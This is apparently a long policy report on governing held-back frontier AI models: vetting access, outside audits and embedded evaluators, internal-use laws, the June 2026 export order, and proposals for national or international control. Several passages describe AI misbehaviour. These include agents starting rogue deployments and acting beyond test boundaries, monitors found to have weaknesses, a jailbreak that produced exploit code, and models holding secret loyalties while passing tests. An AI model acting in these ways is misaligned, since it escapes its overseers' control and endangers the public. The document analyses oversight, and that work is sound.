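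Monitoring the volume of use would help only in some cases. If 25 approved users shared those requests over 30 days, each would make about 670 a day. That would be strange for people typing questions, but an automated scan of a large program might make as many. The developer would have to look at what the questions cover. A customer repairing a product will probably keep returning to the same code, while one trying to copy one of the model's abilities needs examples from many different programs.

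Returning only finished results protects better against copying than direct access does, because the customer never sees the model's full answer and cannot freely choose the questions. But finished results are less useful to an expert who wants to question the model about a difficult flaw. Anthropic offers both arrangements, so its protection depends most on how well it vets the customers with direct access.

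### Who gets protected first

Glasswing began with some of the world's richest companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, described it as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". The best argument for this choice is that these companies' software is so widely used. A repair to Windows or Chrome protects even a village clinic that has no access to Mythos, and giving every clinic its own access and the staff to use it would take far longer.

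The argument doesn't cover software that only a few people use. A city's water system may run on a program written by a local contractor, and a national tax office may have built its own. Nobody at a large American company will scan that code. Smaller maintainers of shared software can also get nothing, or get the results without access to the model. Stenberg headed the account of his part in Glasswing "My (non-) access".

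The June expansion reached beyond the United States, mainly to friendly countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times report that names 14 countries, including France, India, Japan and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said it wanted to extend the programme's geographical reach much further. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, of which Glasswing included only about 200.

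There are security reasons to be selective. Each new organisation gives a thief another possible way in, and a hostile government could force a local company to share its access. Selecting on these grounds also excludes people who have no influence over their government and whose hospitals are just as exposed to attack. Wider access through Claude Security and the lower tiers has reduced the problem, but an organisation must still know the programme exists, pay for the service and prove its identity to Anthropic to use these routes.

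A private company also makes these choices about public safety. Anthropic knows the model well and could admit its first partners quickly, whereas a public process might have taken up much of the five-month head start. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in which customers come to depend on its products. Shevlane suggested letting a trusted and neutral third party decide which uses to permit. The US government takes part in Anthropic's reviews of the most dangerous work, but an applicant in a country on bad terms with the US would hardly consider that government neutral.

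Even when a repair is free, organisations that are slow to install it can remain at risk. Anthropic counts an open-source flaw as fixed once the maintainers release the repair, even if users haven't installed it. A skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, then exploit it wherever the old version is still running. A small hospital with no security staff may take months to install a repair that a large bank might install within hours.

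## Outside inspection and legal duties

The public has almost no evidence of what a model can do or how it behaves if no outsider can use it. This can also distort the public's view of the whole field. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models, which had finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. METR, which could include the unreleased models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

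Governments require more information from some other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing begins. Inspection of AI companies is still mostly voluntary, and its depth depends on what each developer agrees to show.

### Risk reports and outside reviews

The simplest form of inspection is a risk report, in which a developer publishes its own assessment of the dangers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Readers can judge whether a report's argument makes sense, but they cannot easily tell what the developer has left out.

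An outside reviewer who sees the unredacted report is in a better position. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, it gave METR an unredacted report about Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

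METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review of the part on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not check it against other company records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

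METR also had extensive unpublished data for the part on automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this unwelcome finding, which is encouraging evidence about the review process. The finding also matters because an early warning threshold is only useful if the company notices when its models have crossed it.

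### Testing unreleased models

Testers can observe a model directly, whereas reviewers of a report depend on the developer's account of it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI supplied the final model, a variant it called "railfree", and access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

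Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before launch, when staff may already have been using it for weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company itself, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model.

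METR tried to address some of these problems by assessing companies instead of individual models. Its pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential details could be made public, and published a joint report.

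METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly able to withstand security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

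The companies could redact their own information but had no right to approve the joint report, which was an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information, so a fifth company could have joined and then withdrawn because it disliked the findings, without readers knowing.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

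An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to unreleased models and internal records. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

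Apollo and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, have disclosed their terms in some detail. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Further details of Apollo's terms come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
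|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do models try to undermine the measures that control them, and would anyone notice? | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Access | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
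| Limits on access | OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Publication | Two public reports | One public report, with no results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

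Both organisations may tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for a held-back model. If Transluce found that such a model deceives its users, it could report this to the committee, which might lead OpenAI to fix the problem, but it could not publish the finding. Apollo's second report should help outsiders more, because it will cover internal use.

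In its first assessment, METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR may choose what to investigate within that run, using a sample of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records. In a second assessment, METR will examine OpenAI's monitors, but in November the two sides had not agreed its scope. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already spent three weeks attacking those monitors and found several new weaknesses, which METR announced in October.

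Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could well make the models safer, but Goodfire is closer to a specialist supplier than to an inspector.

### How this compares with an employee's access

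Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR proposed in October that assessors get roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower in scope than this proposal.

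Assessors also have limited contact with OpenAI's staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

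That rule could deter the employees whom an inspector most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager is hiding a dangerous test result can't quietly tell Apollo. Even when an approved employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

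Staff may have another reason to be careful. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had promised so much more. The published terms support the researchers' view, though their dismissal may have influenced it.

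OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no set standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, and these agreements go well beyond a short test before launch. Apollo will have four months, whereas after the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had only six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they considered much less reliable than people.

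Still, Mowshowitz notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is a large omission, because OpenAI has already had a run continue after it should have stopped. Testing the model would not necessarily reveal such a failure.

Anthropic's closest comparable step so far is METR's 11-week study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying METR interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models. METR could discuss those models in public, which Transluce cannot do at OpenAI.

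METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that the study began well before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it. The study therefore shows what Anthropic will allow for one question, but not whether it has kept that wider commitment.

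### Which laws apply before release

A law that applies only when a product goes on sale does not cover a model that its developer keeps. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, cover internal use as well. They require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. Mondaq reported in April 2026, in "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models", that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

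| | Duties before release | Where duties begin late or are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Assess risks from internal use; send quarterly summaries; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; provide an anonymous channel for staff concerns | Public reports on a model are due only when a third party gets access; "extensive" internal use has no definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar assessments and summaries; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | The same gaps, and the law covers only models with a connection to New York |
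| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess systemic risks throughout a model's life; keep a general safety framework; report serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model are due only when the developer places it on the market; nobody has tested whether internal use counts |

Under both state laws, a developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper pointed out in January 2026 that neither law explains what "extensively" means. It could depend on how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how much they rely on it. A developer could let 50 engineers use a model for a month and classify this as research rather than extensive use.

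The quarterly summaries can also arrive too late. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement, less than half a quarter, so a company could start using a similar model internally and release it to outside customers between two summaries. The model could also change a lot in that time. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but the company decides whether any of the changes was large enough to disclose.

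Even a summary that arrives promptly contains only what the developer chooses to put in it. Neither state's law requires developers to include the underlying test data or provides an independent way to check their claims. New York's register will at least show officials which companies to ask about their models, but not which models those companies use internally.

Europe's AI Act could cover internal use because a developer can put an AI system into service "for own use". The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this would not cover a model that speeds up work on commercial products. They also note that the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. The Act's introduction suggests that a company places a model on the market when it builds the model into a system that it puts into service,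 so the duties would apply to most models that staff use for real work. This reading is plausible, but Pistillo is right to treat the question as open until a regulator or court decides it.

If the Act does apply, the Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to reassess a model when its abilities, computing power or tools change materially. This suits a changing internal model better than a fixed review date does, though the developer still decides which changes are material. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. Regulators might therefore learn of a serious incident without ever having seen the model's test results.

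Illinois may add another set of duties. CIO Dive reported that a major AI bill there, SB 315, was awaiting the governor's signature. Unless it covers internal use as explicitly as California's and New York's laws do, a developer could avoid the bill's duties by not releasing a model.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, illustrates that problem. It would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But its only penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. The government would also have to know which developer to ask. A company could therefore ignore its duties for years while using a powerful model internally, and officials might learn of it only from a whistleblower.

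Companies have made a broader promise that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI now has a public promise to keep, but it can still choose an assessment much narrower than the access Altman had promised.

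### Secrecy, security and dependence

Developers have good reasons for keeping some evidence secret. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their research, which would increase the danger. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

His argument is strong for the methods behind the speedup but weaker for evidence about safeguards, since knowing how often a monitor failed doesn't usually help a rival train a better model. A developer can also keep evidence from the public and still show it to some outsiders. METR saw the evidence, freely published its main conclusions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's judgement without publishing the secrets.

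Assessors also need to keep secrets, because a developer who saw their test questions could train its next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines ways to protect both sides through cryptography and special hardware. For example, a secure computer could run an assessor's hidden questions on a developer's hidden model and reveal only the scores. This would help with testing, but an assessor investigating how staff handled an alert would still need to read records and talk to people.

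Outsiders can also create security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries during cybersecurity tests by two outside partners. Anthropic's models had done the same in a partner's test environments.

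These are reasons to bring assessors inside instead of sending models out to them. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on OpenAI's devices, so they don't need to take a model or its records away. Assessors on site could still leak what they learn, and each one adds some risk. But keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own test. If assessors find even one weakness like the one used there before an agent does, the added risk may well be worth taking.

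Assessors' dependence on developers is harder to deal with. METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its four-company pilot. It offered them the silent exit partly for that reason, and did not contest many of the redactions they wanted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, although a regulator might have found them useful.

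Transluce and METR could probably survive without OpenAI's money, but neither could inspect OpenAI's models without its permission. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

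Assessors can reduce the problem by publishing the terms they work under. Transluce will do this using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Readers can then see who approved the staff, what the developer withheld and who could edit the report. Using several assessors also helps, because a company would find it harder to drop them all at once without attracting attention.

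METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold shows that an assessor can contradict a company it depends on for access. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, and a company with more to hide might refuse. Independent assessors would not need a company's consent if they had a legal right to inspect models in internal use. California and New York could create that right, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does so.

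## Whether a company, a state or an international body should hold the system

A legal right to inspect a model would still leave the company holding it, and some people want to take it away. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the US to nationalise its AI companies and give the owners "$20 and bus fare". Others would give the most capable systems to a group of governments.

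Holding a model involves storing its weights, deciding what it may do, choosing its users and being able to switch it off. Different bodies can have these powers. For example, in June 2026 the US government dictated who could use two of Anthropic's models, and as a result nobody could use them, but the government never took the weights.

### The order of 12 June

The government and Anthropic were already disputing who could set limits on the company's models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models it bought for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court.

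On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use one anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

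According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick said he issued the order because military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

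According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

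If that test was sound, it is a strong objection, because the government left those other models on the market. But Anthropic ran the test itself and had a great deal to lose. The government's account is also open to question. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such evaluations. Anthropic says researchers at that centre agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

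Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what standard he had applied and whether he would apply it to other developers.

The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious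 jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two powers the department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

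Neither power clearly covers someone abroad who types a question and reads the answer. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. The order was also much broader than its stated reason, since it barred Canadians and Britons on the basis of a rule about countries such as China and Russia.

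The government could argue that access gives away the technology gradually, because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible case that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled information if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answers.

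No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The law is clearer about weights, which are the technology itself. For a model that never leaves its developer, export controls would therefore mainly affect foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that barring these employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

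### What the government could and could not control

The government had both models switched off within hours by threatening criminal and civil penalties. It did not need to own the company to do this. Its legal position was doubtful, but that made little difference in the short term, because a company that keeps its models running until a court rules risks prosecution.

It could not repair the safeguards, though, and relied on Anthropic's engineers to do that. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, who waited two weeks for even partial access. The order placed no limit on what Anthropic's American staff did with the model. For those 18 days, a public model was in much the same position as one in internal deployment.

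The order probably affected other companies too. An earlier executive order, of 2 June, had only asked developers to voluntarily show new models to the government before release. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler reminded Congress that his bureau can restrict the spread of a model if its developer does not cooperate, and said that companies now know this. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the June letter, and said none was required to. Afterwards Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which is how an official would describe a licensing system, although Congress had not created one.

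Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write the standards. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A shutdown power with published criteria and a right of appeal would be harder to use against a company merely because officials dislike it. The June order gave reason to worry about such misuse, because it came from an administration already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and applied to nobody else.

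### Three holders compared

Governments could go further and take over the model itself, alone or together. The table compares the three kinds of holder.

| Test | Company | One state | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Reportedly at or just below RAND's SL3; limited ability to detect spies | Can vet staff deeply and use secret intelligence, though its own agencies have lost secrets | Can use its members' agencies, but has more people and sites to protect |
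| Competence | Employs the people who built the model | Has to hire those people or contract with their employers | Has the same need, and more governments to consult |
| Accountability | Courts, regulators and shareholders, who see mainly what it discloses | Elections, courts and a legislature, all weaker when the work is secret | Governments watch each other; citizens have little direct say |
| Risk of abuse | Leaders can use the model secretly but have no army | Leaders can combine the model with the army, police and surveillance | One member could seize the computers |
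| Effect on rivals | Other companies keep racing | Other states may race, steal or sabotage | Members stop competing; states left out may not |
| Who benefits | Customers and shareholders | The state's own citizens, and allies it chooses | Members first, then others by agreement |

Companies are the most competent holders, and they can refuse a government's request. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and suffered heavily for it. If the Pentagon had held the weights, only its own officials and soldiers could have refused. Governments can also restrain companies, as happened in June when the government stopped a company from selling a model that the government considered unsafe. Nationalisation would remove both checks because the same body would hold the system and oversee it.

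Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State. He is right that nobody elected their owners. But confiscating the model would give it to that same state, so it would help only if Congress and the courts could control how the state used it.

A government could also gain some control over the model without taking possession of it. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. The company would keep its engineers and its ability to refuse. But a government can veto only the decisions it knows about, so for a model that is not released, the veto would depend on good inspection.

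### Plans for national and shared projects

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official proposal for a national project in November 2024. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. The government would give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so companies might still run the computers. But the US government alone would decide the project's purpose and what access other countries got.

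At the other extreme, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international facility that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, support the facility collectively and share its benefits fairly. Companies could still build narrow AI. This would end the race to build advanced AI if every capable country joined and obeyed. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether countries would agree to the ban or how they would enforce it, which are the hardest parts. A single facility would also be a very attractive target for spies and for anyone who wanted to control the world's most capable system.

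Proposals modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, are usually more modest. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues describe a joint safety project with its own computing power and leading researchers. It would get access to advanced models through agreements with developers, so companies could keep their weights. CERN gives each member state one vote on its council and publishes its results. Equal votes might suit safety research, but a laboratory that studied a dangerous model could not publish everything it found.

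Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, offers a more commercial model. The US and its allies founded it in 1964, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. Members invested and voted in proportion to their use of the network. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. If members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement for some of those decisions fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could only delay these decisions.

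Intelsat's satellites reached every continent within five years. Allies had at first accepted American control partly because the US had promised to renegotiate, and in 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%. A similar promise would be riskier with AGI, because by the time of the talks whoever controlled the system could be too far ahead for anyone to hold them to the promise.

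### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a detailed plan based on this history. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would pay one or more companies to develop the system, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. China could join later. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

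The US would own 52% of the project, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to countries and companies. Votes would follow ownership, and most matters would need only a simple majority, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. For these, the US would need the support of five other founders. The other members could never outvote the US, because they would hold at most 48% of the votes.

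The two-thirds rule may be weaker than it looks, because only countries could vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining 77% counted, the US would have 52/77 of the vote, or about 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and the only real check on it would be the need for other founders to agree.

Forethought would also limit American power physically. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding country a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Any four could keep a stored model locked. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the data centres would be in the US, which could try to seize a running system. Forethought therefore wants every data centre to have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries can use.

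A multilateral project would be slower than a national one and harder to keep secret. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that such a project could stop the technology from spreading. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, which was part of the appeal of joining. A project that built dangerous AI would have to withhold much of this from its members, who would then have less reason to stay.

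### Deterrence without a shared holder

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state trying to dominate the world through AI would provoke sabotage by its rivals. The rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, move on to physical attacks on data centres. Fear of sabotage would deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and their strategy does not rely on rival states building AI together. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be too conspicuous to escape sabotage. They also want states to track advanced chips and keep terrorists from obtaining model weights.

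| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who votes | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The government or its contractors | Nobody outside that government | Whoever the government chooses |
| MAGIC | The single facility | Member states, collectively | Members share the benefits |
| Safety project modelled on CERN | Developers, unless they agree to share | Member states; CERN gives each one vote | Researchers in the project |
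| Intelsat for AGI | The founders, each with an encrypted part | Member countries, by ownership | Members, and others in good standing through a restricted service |
| Mutual deterrence | Each state or its companies | Nobody, because there is no joint body | Each holder decides |

Deterrence needs no treaty, so it is the easiest of these options to start. It works best against a huge training run that satellites and spies can find. It works much less well against a model that already exists, because attacking a data centre does not destroy copies stored elsewhere, and a rival may not know about a secret model. A state that wrongly suspected a rival of hiding a model could start a war.

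### How a few people could take power

All these plans put a very capable system in the hands of relatively few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might use such a system to seize control of a country. Coups have usually needed many supporters, and soldiers or officials could stop one by refusing orders. Advanced AI could remove that protection in three ways.

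- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone.
- Someone who controls an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that the model passes its tests and serves its customers normally but later acts for that person. Military robots with such a loyalty could carry out the coup.
- A few senior people could keep a system's best abilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning for themselves, and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them.

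A developer also creates exclusive access when it holds a model back. Limiting a model to fewer people makes criminal misuse less likely, but it gives those who can still use the model a greater advantage. A secret loyalty, like other hidden faults, could also pass from one model to later models that it helps to train.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to forbid their systems from helping with a coup, inspect them for secret loyalties and share the systems' abilities among several groups. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. For example, if an army bought its robots from three independent suppliers and one supplier's robots were secretly loyal to someone else, the other robots could resist them.

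A model's refusal to help with a coup gives little protection if its developer also keeps a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing, so the rule must also cover who may run that version. It is unclear what a model should do in a disputed election, when each side accuses the other of attempting a coup. Inspectors may miss a secret loyalty if the model recognises their tests, which is a reason to let several independent teams examine the training data and the changes people made to it.

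No country could yet run its army or civil service mainly on AI, so an AI coup does not seem imminent. It would still be better to set the rules now, because the leaders who would have to accept limits may be much less willing once they have something to gain by refusing.

A more difficult objection is that sharing spreads the danger. Wide release would stop any one group from having exclusive abilities, but would give the same abilities to criminals and terrorists. Even sharing among trusted institutions increases the risk. If each has a 1% chance per year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one of ten independent holders does so is nearly 10% per year.

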